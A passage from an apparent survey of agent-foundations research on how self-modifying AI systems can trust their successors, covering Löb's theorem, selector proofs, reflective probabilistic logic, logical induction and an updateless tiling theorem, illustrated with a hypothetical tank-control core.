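1. If M2 acts, the theory proves that this action achieves □^κ2 G.
2. Every theorem is assertible, so □(M2's action achieves □^κ2 G).
3. M2 does act, and by capture this is assertible too. Therefore □(□^κ2 G), which is □^κ1 G.

The guarantee about false statements fails when the theory includes the κi, for a reason that Weaver's paper does not consider. Weaver assumes that the earlier results still hold. For every n, the first n equations prove κ1 ≥ n. The theory can verify this, so it proves that for every n, □(κ1 ≥ n). By axiom 4, it then proves □(for every n, κ1 ≥ n). The statement inside this box is contradictory, since taking n = κ1 + 1 gives κ1 ≥ κ1 + 1. The theory therefore proves □(0 = 1), and with it □^κ1 G for any goal G. A core built this way would pass every command, including the command d that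 bursts the tank.

Using specific numbers of boxes avoids the problem. Suppose the first core requires a proof of safety with 1,000 boxes, its successor requires one with 999, and so on. The derivation still works, and because S is sound, every core's actions are safe. All the cores use the same theory, but the chain ends after a thousand upgrades, like a chain that steps down from T+1000. One advantage of boxes over nested uses of "provably" is that axiom 4 can combine separate claims about infinitely many commands into one.

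### Consistency one proof at a time

Weaver's argument for □Con(S_□) relies on a fact that also holds for PA: PA proves that, for every number n, PA proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, uses a fact of this kind to argue that PA can prove its own consistency. Artemov reads David Hilbert as treating consistency as a scheme, an infinite list of claims that 0 is not a proof of a contradiction, that 1 is not, and so on. Con(PA) combines these claims into one sentence, which is stronger in PA because "for every x" also covers nonstandard numbers, which encode no actual proof.

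Artemov establishes the scheme with a "selector proof", which pairs a procedure that produces a PA-proof of each claim with a PA-proof that the procedure always works. Given a derivation D, the procedure finds a finite set of PA's axioms that includes all those D uses. PA proves each such set consistent, so it proves that D does not end in a contradiction. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the result to ZF and many similar theories. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI and theorem provers that verify themselves.

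Logicians debated an earlier version in the 2019 mailing-list thread *Provability of Consistency*, where Timothy Chow objected to the principle that proving each instance of a scheme is enough. Chow argued that, under this principle, if someone proved Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) by any method, it would count as provable by Hilbert's elementary methods. A selector proof also requires PA to prove that PA proves every instance.

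Richard Kimberly Heck raised a more damaging objection, which appears with a reply in Artemov (2019), *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. For any theory T that contains basic arithmetic, even PA plus the axiom 0 = 1, a weak arithmetic proves "for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1". If n is not such a proof, T proves this by calculation. If n is such a proof, T proves everything, including that n is not one. Artemov replied that this was not his proposal. In the 2026 paper, he requires the procedure to come from a genuine argument for consistency, which excludes Heck's trick. He accepts that this requires an informal judgment, but argues that the usual view does too, because it must exclude artificial consistency statements that PA proves.

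The tank core needs a conclusion about the tank, whichever side is right about the word "consistency". Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so a core that insists on an ordinary proof of safety gets nothing from them. Suppose instead that the core also accepts selector proofs, so that it passes a command if T proves "for every tick t, T proves that the pressure at t is within L". Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly what this allows. For a mechanically checkable property F, T has a selector proof of the scheme F(0), F(1), F(2), ... if and only if T proves

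Con(T) → for every x, F(x).

A core that accepts selector proofs for Π1 goals is therefore in effect using T + Con(T). It can approve a successor that acts on ordinary proofs in T. To approve a successor that also accepts selector proofs, it would need a selector proof in T that T + Con(T) is consistent, which Gadsby's result rules out. Accepting selector proofs thus allows one upgrade, the same as adding Con(T) as an axiom.

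## Probabilities that describe themselves

A core that acted on probabilities instead of proofs would only have to assign a high enough probability to its successor's reasoning being reliable. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took up this idea in 2013 in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They proved that a system can assign probabilities to every sentence of a language, including sentences about those same probabilities, and describe its own assignments correctly to within any margin of error.

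MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The theorem shows that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic has a formula True for which it proves φ ↔ True(φ) for every sentence φ of its own language. The diagonal lemma supplies a liar sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to ¬True(G), which contradicts G ↔ True(G). The usual remedy is a hierarchy of truth predicates. Another is to leave some sentences neither true nor false, but Soares's *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that this leaves many sentences of interest undefined along with the paradoxical ones. Assigning probabilities to such sentences preserves more information about them.

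### Almost exact self-knowledge

Let T be a theory that can describe real numbers, such as ZFC, and add a symbol Pr for probability to its language. ℙ(φ) is the probability the system assigns to a sentence φ, and Pr(φ) is the term in the language meant to refer to that probability. Nothing yet makes the two agree, so the system could assign probability 1 to both φ and "Pr(φ) = 0".

The first requirement is that ℙ be coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over complete, consistent theories makes ℙ(φ) the chance of drawing a theory that contains φ. A complete theory proves or disproves every sentence. Coherence gives contradictions probability 0 and ensures that ℙ(φ) is always the sum of ℙ(φ and ψ) and ℙ(φ and not ψ). Christiano and his co-authors also require every theorem of T to have probability 1. Below, the system is "certain" of a statement if it gives the statement probability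 1.

The second requirement is their reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

The inequalities have to be strict. Let H be a sentence that T proves equivalent to Pr(H) < 1/2, roughly "my probability is below one half". If the system were certain of the exact value of ℙ(H), every value would lead to a contradiction. With a value below 1/2, it would be certain of H, so ℙ(H) would have to be 1. With a value of 1/2 or more, it would be certain that H is false, so ℙ(H) would have to be 0.

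The principle as stated still rules out every value of ℙ(H) except 1/2. Suppose ℙ(H) is exactly 1/2. For any open interval around 1/2, such as 0.499 to 0.501, the system is certain that Pr(H) lies inside it, but it is not certain whether Pr(H) is below 1/2. The sentence "Pr(H) is below 1/2" is H itself, so the system gives it probability 1/2 without contradiction.

This solution depends on nonstandard numbers. With probability 1/2, the lottery makes Pr(H) fall below 1/2 by an amount smaller than 1/k for every ordinary number k. For each particular k, the system therefore assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(H) is within 1/k of 1/2, but it assigns probability at most 1/2 to the statement that this holds for every k. If the probability of a general statement had to be the limit, as k grows, of the probability that its first k cases all hold, the system would assign probability 1 to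 Pr(H) being exactly 1/2, and the contradiction would return. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir studied probabilities that follow this limit rule. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no formula of arithmetic defines such an assignment for the whole language.

### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof uses a fixed point. For any coherent ℙ that gives T's theorems probability 1, let f(ℙ) be the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to T's theorems and to every statement a < Pr(φ) < b for which a < ℙ(φ) < b is true. This set is not empty, because T's axioms do not mention Pr, so Pr can be interpreted as ℙ. A fixed point is a ℙ that belongs to f(ℙ). Such a ℙ gives probability 1 to the correct intervals for its own values, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

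Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a ℙ if the coherent assignments form a compact, convex set, each f(ℙ) is convex, and f has a closed graph. A set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. The graph is closed if, whenever assignments ℙₙ converge to ℙ and members of f(ℙₙ) converge to ℙ′, ℙ′ belongs to f(ℙ).

For example, with the sentence H, every member of f(ℙ) gives H probability 1 if ℙ(H) is below 1/2, and probability 0 if ℙ(H) is above 1/2. An ordinary function that jumped from 1 to 0 like this would have no fixed point. But when ℙ(H) is exactly 1/2, the members of f(ℙ) can give H any probability, including 1/2.

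The closed graph is also why the intervals are open. If a sequence of values converges to a number strictly between a and b, all the values from some point on lie between a and b. This can fail if the interval includes its endpoints. For example, 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on converge to 1/2, which is in the interval [1/2, 1], but every term is below 1/2.

Kakutani's theorem does not determine a unique assignment. For example, the opposite of H is a sentence equivalent to "my probability is above one half". The post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* points out that the reflection principle leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 as candidates for this sentence's probability and does not obviously narrow the choice further.

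### Where Löb's proof breaks down

The reflection principle has a consequence that looks like the self-trust Löb's theorem forbids:

if ℙ(Pr(φ) ≥ a) > 0, then ℙ(φ) ≥ a.

The same post shows what happens to Löb's argument. Let d be the command that bursts the tank, and let B be a sentence equivalent to "if Pr(B) > 0, then Pr(Safe(d)) = 1".

1. Suppose ℙ(B) > 0. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that Pr(B) > 0.
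2. B and Pr(B) > 0 together imply Pr(Safe(d)) = 1, so this last statement has positive probability.
3. By the self-trust rule, ℙ(Safe(d)) = 1.

So if ℙ(B) > 0, then ℙ(Safe(d)) = 1. This is B itself, with the actual probabilities in place of Pr. The next step in Löb's proof would be to conclude B, but the system can't take it, because it assigns probability 1 only to facts about its probabilities that remain true when those probabilities change slightly. The conditional may hold only because ℙ(B) is exactly 0, in which case any increase in ℙ(B) would make the conditional false. In fact T refutes Safe(d), so ℙ(Safe(d)) = 0, and by the three steps ℙ(B) = 0.

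### Procrastination with probabilities

Fallenstein showed in *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014) that the system is still vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves the pressing of a button to its successors. Let E(n) be the statement that some agent after agent n presses the button. Suppose the agents can look up the values of ℙ, and agent n presses the button only if ℙ(E(n)) is below 0.999. Suppose also that ℙ(E(n)) is below 0.999 for some n.

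1. E(n+1) implies E(n), so ℙ(E(n+1)) is also below 0.999.
2. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that Pr(E(n+1)) < 0.999.
3. By the agents' rule, it is then certain that agent n+1 presses the button.
4. Agent n+1 comes after agent n, so ℙ(E(n)) = 1, which contradicts the assumption.

So ℙ(E(n)) is at least 0.999 for every n, and nobody ever presses the button. The argument uses only coherence and the reflection principle, so choosing a different fixed point or threshold does not help. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a parallel proof for devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

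As with proofs, a deadline avoids the paradox. If only presses by agents 0 to 100 count, agent 100 has nobody to leave the button to. The discussion of reflective oracles reaches the same conclusion for any chain that must end, whether because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown.

The same post reports Fallenstein's suggestion to allow only goals on which sufficiently late actions have little effect. For instance, if a press by agent n is worth 2^(−n), waiting is worth at most half as much as pressing now, so agent 0 presses at once. According to the post, one could probably prove a general result for such goals, but it does not include a proof. This kind of discounting would be a poor choice for the tank, because a burst in the distant future would count for almost nothing.

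The pressure limit doesn't need discounting. If the pressure ever passes L, it does so at a definite tick, after the cores have compared finitely many probabilities with their thresholds. Unless one of those comparisons was an exact tie, the system assigns probability 1 to all their results, and therefore to the failure, so it cannot give the tank's safety a high probability when the tank is going to burst. The engineers can handle ties by having the core shut the plant down. This protection doesn't extend to a promise to eventually answer every vent request, because that promise is never broken at a definite tick.

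### Approving one successor, but not a chain

That protection means only that the system will not wrongly approve a successor. To be useful, it must also approve good ones. According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, some assignments satisfy the reflection principle and are also certain of their own coherence. With one of these, a core can approve a successor that issues a command c only if Pr(Safe(c)) is above 0.999:

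1. If Safe(c) is false, the pressure passes L at some tick, and T proves this by calculation.
2. By coherence, Pr(Safe(c)) is then 0.
3. So for every command c, if Pr(Safe(c)) > 0.999, then Safe(c).

The core is certain of the third line as a general statement, so it does not have to predict the successor's commands. The successor also uses the same probabilities as its parent. A core that acts on proofs in T cannot achieve all of this.

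The difficulty comes with the next handover. Suppose the successor may also install a further core K if Pr gives K's safety a probability above 0.999. What K does depends on the values of Pr, so if K is going to burst the tank, T can no longer prove it by calculation alone. The first core would have to know that Pr is right about K's use of Pr. The natural way to know this is through the reflection principle itself, stated as a general claim inside the system:

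for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that the system cannot be certain of this inner principle. To see why, let G be a sentence equivalent to Pr(G) < 1, and suppose the system is certain of the inner principle and of its own coherence.

1. Inside the system, Pr(G) < 1 would imply that Pr(G) = 1, by the inner principle and the definition of G. So the system is certain that Pr(G) = 1.
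2. It is therefore certain that G is false, and ℙ(G) = 0.
3. By the original reflection principle, it is then certain that Pr(G) < 1. But this is G, so ℙ(G) = 1, a contradiction.

The post on coherence strengthens the result by showing that the system cannot give any positive probability to the inner principle and its own coherence together. A system certain of its coherence must therefore give the inner principle probability 0, even though the principle is true of it. The post's author had hoped for a small positive probability, which the system could have raised by repeatedly conditioning on the principle. The post also states that other coherent assignments give the inner principle probability 1 but violate the original one. A system with such an assignment would be useless to a core, because it would be certain that it describes itself correctly when it does not.

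Weaker versions have similar problems. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a minimal set of axioms becomes inconsistent with only one addition, that whoever is certain of φ is certain of being certain, which is the counterpart of D3 in the proof of Löb's theorem. A reply in the comments on the coherence post suggests that allowing a small fixed margin of error would also fail, though nobody there worked out the details. Soares's walkthrough leaves open whether any version that captures what makes reflection useful can be both true of the system and believed by it with certainty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, conclude that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

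### No program can calculate the probabilities

A core that could look up ℙ would learn a lot about which commands are safe. T refutes Safe(c) for every unsafe command c, so if ℙ assigns a positive probability to a command's safety, the command is safe, whether or not anyone can prove it.

No program, however, can even roughly estimate all of these values. Suppose a program could calculate every ℙ(φ) to within 0.1. The planner could then write a routine that estimates the probability that the routine itself opens the inlet, then opens the inlet if the estimate is below one half and leaves it shut otherwise. The routine finishes, so T proves whether it opens the inlet, and the correct probability is either 1 or 0. If the routine opens the inlet, the correct probability is 1 but the estimate was below one half. If it leaves the inlet shut, the correct probability is 0 but the estimate was at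 least one half. Either way the estimate is wrong by at least 0.5, which contradicts the assumed accuracy of 0.1. H avoids this contradiction because it refers to its probability only through the symbol Pr, and no calculation in T settles the value of Pr(H).

The existence proof doesn't give the engineers a program to install, because Kakutani's theorem provides no method for finding the fixed point. A program could instead produce estimates that approach a coherent assignment over time, but coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that such a program might give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof. A core has to decide about a valve before then, so it needs probabilities that are reasonable even without a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) set out to compute such probabilities in *Logical Induction*.

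## Logical induction: learning to trust one's future beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds called days. On day n it assigns a probability ℙ_n(φ) to each sentence φ in a finite list, and it keeps revising the list every day forever. Unlike the probabilities in the previous section, these are computable, but they become fully coherent only in the limit.

The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 90 cents for Safe(c) means a 90% probability that command c keeps the tank within its limit. The program slowly receives theorems from outside. By day n, for example, it may have received every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is for prices to become accurate long before the proofs arrive.

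### A market that no efficient trader can beat

A trader is a program that produces a strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to that day.

Since most sentences are unsettled on any given day, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and if it labels as true every theorem received so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above, so that it risks a fixed sum for unlimited possible gains. A logical inductor is a sequence of price lists that no efficient trader exploits.

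Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. Until the theorem was proved, on day t, the trader could lose at most 50 cents per share. From then on, every share would be worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader would gain 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, a trader might buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5, and once "φ or ψ" is proved, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

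### How the program finds its prices

The prices must be set to account for trades that depend on those same prices. One difficult case is a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would always win. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require strategies to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the trade. A continuous trader might buy 10 × (0.5 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling, so it would make no trade at exactly 50 cents.

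For any one trader, a subroutine called MarketMaker looks for prices at which the trader cannot profit. One can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, then cutting the result off at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it gains nothing in any world. These prices may be irrational, so MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The trader's total gains therefore stay below $1.

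Two more subroutines extend this to all efficient traders at once:

- Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget in some plausible world.
- TradingFirm goes through a list of all efficient traders and admits the kth on day k. It runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget and gives trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). The weighted losses of all of them together cannot exceed $2.

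Each day MarketMaker sets prices against TradingFirm's combined strategy, keeping TradingFirm's gains below $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. That copy's weighted gains would grow without limit while all the others together lost at most $2, so TradingFirm would also exploit the market. This contradicts the $1 bound, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

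The existence proof in the previous section also used a fixed point, but that one was exact and covered every sentence. Here the program needs only an approximate fixed point for the finitely many sentences that the day's traders mention. The search is still extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

### What the prices learn

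Every price converges, because if one kept swinging forever, a trader could profit by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent and give all theorems probability 1.

A logical inductor stands out for how early it learns. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., then ℙ_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose the planner generates commands by a quick and regular method, and the nth command is provably safe but the shortest proof has 2^n pages. For all large n, the day-n price of the claim that this command is safe is still close to $1. Otherwise, a trader could make unlimited profits by betting on the pattern.

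Garrabrant and colleagues also examine counterparts of H, the sentence from the previous section that refers to its own probability. For p between 0 and 1, let χ_n be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to ℙ_n(χ_n) < p. As n grows, ℙ_n(χ_n) tends to p. They compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely you think the claim "you will assign this claim a probability below 80%" is. Your estimate ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side of it the scanner will show.

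### The self-trust theorem

The theorem compares today's prices with those on a later day, f(n). The function f can be any rule for choosing later days that is quick enough to calculate by the time the day arrives. The theorem also needs a soft threshold, Ind_δ(x > p), which is 0 when x is at most p and 1 when x is at least p + δ, and rises in a straight line in between. Let 1(φ) be the quantity that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let 𝔼_n be the expected value of a quantity according to the prices on day n. For every efficiently generated sequence of sentences φ_n, with suitable thresholds p_n and widths δ_n,

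𝔼_n[1(φ_n) · Ind_δn(ℙ_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n · 𝔼_n[Ind_δn(ℙ_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)].

The symbol ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to 0 as n grows. Roughly, today's inductor gives φ a probability of at least p on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above p.

Let φ_n be Safe(c_n), p_n be 0.9, and f(n) be n + 365. Suppose today's prices imply a 20% chance that the price of Safe(c_n) will be clearly above 90 cents a year from now. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so today's probability that c_n is safe and the price will be clearly above 90 cents must be at least about 0.18. Dividing by 0.2 shows that today's probability that c_n is safe, given that the price will be clearly above 90 cents, is at least about 0.9. Today's unconditional price for Safe(c_n) may be much lower.

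To see why, suppose the joint probability were only 0.15. A trader could pay 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if both things happen, and collect 18 cents by promising to pay 90 cents if the price is above 90 cents in a year, which would leave it 3 cents ahead. If the price is lower, the share and the promise are both worthless, and the trader keeps the 3 cents. If the price is above 90 cents, the trader owes 90 cents but holds what has become a share in Safe(c_n), which it can sell for more than that. A trader that repeated this on enough days would exploit the market.

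The soft threshold is essential. Let φ_n be equivalent to "on day f(n), the price of φ_n will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ_n is false by definition, so today's inductor should not trust that price at all, but with a sharp threshold the theorem would require it to. The soft threshold lets an inductor know better than its later self about paradoxical sentences while deferring to it about ordinary ones.

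The theorem also satisfies the Vingean principle. The prices on day f(n) may take far longer to calculate than today's, and the inductor defers to them without calculating them first. The later inductor uses the same algorithm and the same theory, so this kind of trust does not require successors to use weaker theories.

The self-trust theorem is much weaker, however, than the principle that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof-based core, which covers every command. The self-trust theorem gives an average, with an error that tends to 0. Because the error applies to the two expected values and not to their ratio, the theorem is weakest for rare events. If the chance of a high price later is 20%, an error of 0.001 lowers the bound on the conditional probability from 0.9 to 0.895. If the chance is only 0.1%, the same error can lower the bound to −0.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

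### Trust in PA, up to any finite length

An inductor also comes to trust the theory it receives theorems from. Let f now be any computable function, however fast it grows. For an inductor over PA, the price on day n of

no proof in PA with at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction

tends to $1. This follows from what the inductor learns about theorems. There are only finitely many proofs with at most f(n) symbols, and if PA is consistent, PA can check them all and prove the sentence. The check might take longer than the age of the universe, but the sentence itself is short.

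The same argument works for any other consistent theory that a program can list. An inductor over PA comes to trust ZFC for proofs of any such length, provided ZFC is consistent, even though ZFC is the stronger theory. An inductor that trusted every theory until someone found a contradiction would do the same. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that, for an efficiently generated sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability an inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being consistent tends to 0 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are enormous.

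This gives a core a bounded form of the statement it was missing: no command with a safety proof in PA of at most f(n) symbols takes the pressure above L within f(n) ticks. This claim is true if PA is sound, and PA can prove it by checking the cases. Its price therefore tends to $1, and an inductor can come to trust a successor that searches for its own proofs in PA, up to a horizon that grows as fast as the engineers choose.

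The unrestricted sentence Con(PA) behaves differently. Its price never converges to $1, as one can show by following a trader with $1 to spend that bets on "PA is inconsistent":

1. When the price of this sentence falls below 50 cents, the trader spends 50 cents and gets at least one share. When it falls below 25 cents, the trader spends another 25 cents on at least one more, and so on.
2. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem. So on every day there is a plausible world in which PA is inconsistent and each share is worth $1.
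3. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect unlimited shares for less than $1 in total, and would exploit the market.

The price of "PA is inconsistent" therefore stays above some positive number from some day on, and the limiting price of Con(PA) is below $1. On any single day the price of Con(PA) may still be exactly $1, because an inductor can make arbitrary mistakes on finitely many days. The trader in this argument never collects any money, since the worlds in which its holdings are valuable contain a nonstandard proof that no one will ever find. The definition of exploitation includes these worlds because no theorem of PA rules them out.

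The same holds for every sentence that PA leaves open. The limiting probability differs from 0 and 1 by at least a constant times 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues do not show that the limit for Con(PA) is high. Engineers who already accept Con(PA) can condition the prices on it to get a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA). That inductor, in turn, never becomes certain that PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

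### What a core could do with prices

If the tank's core used an inductor over PA and issued any command whose safety was priced at 90 cents or more, it could issue many safe commands whose proofs of safety are too long to find, and perhaps some that have no such proof in PA. But it would give up certainty in several ways.

The most basic problem is that the theorems concern the limit. Changing the prices on any finite number of days, in any way at all, leaves a logical inductor. The definition therefore allows an inductor to price the disastrous command d at $1 every day for the first thousand years. Choosing one specific inductor doesn't remove the problem, because no program can calculate how long to wait. To see this, suppose a program could calculate, for every command c and every small ε, a day after which the price of Safe(c) stays below ε if c is unsafe. One could then find out whether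 any given command is unsafe by running two searches:

- Simulate the tank under c and wait for the pressure to pass L.
- Look for some ε for which the price of Safe(c) is still ε or more after the calculated day.

If c is unsafe, the first search ends. If c is safe, PA does not refute Safe(c), so the limiting price of Safe(c) is positive and the second search ends. Together the two searches would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule gives, for each theorem, a day by which its price is close to $1.

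Another difficulty is that the inductor's early accuracy covers only sequences of sentences that a program can generate efficiently. A planner with more computing power than the traders could search billions of commands for an unsafe one that the inductor currently rates as too likely to be safe, and no theorem about the inductor rules this out. The same search would fail against a core that checks proofs, because an unsafe command has no proof of safety.

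The planner could even use the paradoxical sentences. Let r_n be a routine that calculates the price of its own safety on day n, opens the inlet fully if the price is at least 90 cents, and otherwise does nothing. Then r_n is safe exactly when that price is below 90 cents. The core issues r_n exactly when the price is at least 90 cents, so it issues r_n exactly when r_n is unsafe. The price tends to 90 cents, and Garrabrant and colleagues' results imply that the proportion of safe routines among r_1, r_2, ... keeps returning to about 90%. Infinitely many of the routines are therefore unsafe, and the core issues all of those.

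A soft threshold helps here, as it did in the theorem. The core could issue each command with a probability that rises from 0 at a price of 90 cents to 1 at 95 cents. If the planner's routine uses a threshold of 93 cents, the routine's price ends up so close to 93 cents that the core issues it about 60% of the time, whether the price is slightly above or slightly below the threshold. Over suitable stretches of days, about 93% of the routines the core issues are safe, which matches their prices, and the other 7% burst the tank.

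A price is not a proof that the safety rule holds, and the risk adds up over a chain of upgrades. If each of 100 successors independently had a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be below 0.003%. A much higher threshold would help if the prices deserved that much confidence, but their guarantees never establish this for a particular day. (Accepting upgrades on statistical evidence from tests is a separate approach, which the next section takes up.)

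Finally, self-trust covers only the inductor's own later prices. The trader in the example profits by selling a share back to the same market a year later. If the later price came from a successor of a different design, the trader could not sell at that price and would have to hold the share until a proof settled whether c_n was safe. An inductor can still learn to rely on another program whose predictions PA keeps confirming, but this requires a track record, and PA may never confirm a prediction about what happens forever.

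### From later beliefs to successors

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Getting from self-trust to a chain of upgrades requires adding a decision rule and showing that an agent following it would not want to replace the rule. In the project description *seeking collaborators*, the researcher Abram Demski mentions a limited result of this kind, by a colleague called Sam, for agents based on logical induction. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Tiling Agents*, lists *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, both from 2018 by a writer called Diffractor.

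One natural approach is to let the agent compare two futures on day t. In the first, it goes on choosing its own actions. In the second, some other algorithm X chooses them until day f(t), and then the agent takes over again. The agent should expect at least as much utility from the first future as from the second. Two things go wrong:

- A trader can correct the agent's estimate only by betting on a sentence that names X's actions. If X is slow, an efficient trader cannot work out which actions those are, so it cannot even write the sentence down.
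- If the distant future counts for less and less, then by day t the choices between t and f(t) make almost no difference to total utility. The two estimates approach each other for every X, including one that wrecks everything it can. The theorem is then true but empty.

Rescaling the utility each day, so that the choices still open always count fully, avoids the second problem.

### A tiling theorem for updateless agents

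In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) at first set logical induction aside and work with an ordinary probability distribution. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles, but Demski and colleagues do so in what they call mathematical sketches. They also introduce a new definition of trust, under which one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

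Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent's policy is a table that gives an action for each possible observation. When the agent observes o, it takes the action a that maximizes

E(u | my policy gives a at o),

where u is utility and the expected value comes from the agent's original probabilities, before any observation. Roughly, it does what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. This is the version known as UDT 1.0. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once. Demski and colleagues prove in a few lines that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if utility depends only on outward behavior, but they find the result unsatisfying. A single calculation has already settled every future action, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

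UDT 1.0 chooses an action for one observation at a time, without knowing what it will do for the others. The main theorem is that, under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. In the tank example, suppose the agent could rewire itself tonight to vent the tank if an alarm sounds tomorrow.

| Assumption | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification. | Rewiring changes only the response to the alarm. |
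| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a response has the same expected utility as pretending to force it and then choosing it freely. | Nothing rewards or punishes the rewiring itself. |
| Faith in joint argmax | Leaving the second choice to the agent's own joint optimization is expected to be at least as good as the best specific pair of actions. | The agent expects its later choice to be worth as much as the best plan it could name tonight. |
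| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the best response to the second observation, judged alone, is also the best when paired with the best first action. | The best response to the alarm fits the best action tonight. |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know what the rule will recommend. | It knows how it will choose when the alarm sounds, but not what. |

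The proof goes step by step through these assumptions:

1. Rewiring itself to vent is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire tonight and then venting at the alarm, by fairness.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best pair of actions, one for tonight that involves no self-modification and one for the alarm.
3. By faith in joint argmax, that pair is worth at most what the agent expects if it takes the best action tonight and leaves the alarm to its own joint optimization.
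4. By action coordination, the ordinary rule gives the same response at the alarm as the joint optimization, and the agent knows that it follows the ordinary rule. The value in step 3 is therefore just the expected utility of the best action tonight that leaves the agent as it is.

The coordination assumption excludes a known weakness of UDT 1.0. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it chooses red, so it would have a good reason to modify itself.

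Demski and colleagues regard faith in joint argmax as one of the proof's two main weaknesses. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The other is that the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. They suggest handling these with the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors, but acknowledge that no feasible computation could do this.

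Even with all five assumptions, the theorem would not let a core approve a better successor. It shows only that the agent has no reason to change itself, and it covers only changes that replace one response with another, not a faster proof checker or a new search method. It also does not show that the agent is safe, because an agent that cares nothing about the pressure has just as little reason to change as one that keeps it within L.

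Demski's *understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that relaxes one of the restrictions. The agent now assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation, instead of treating self-modification as a separate class of actions that always succeed. This is more realistic for a physical plant, where a command to a pump could also damage the core's power supply.

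### Replacing perfect knowledge with learning

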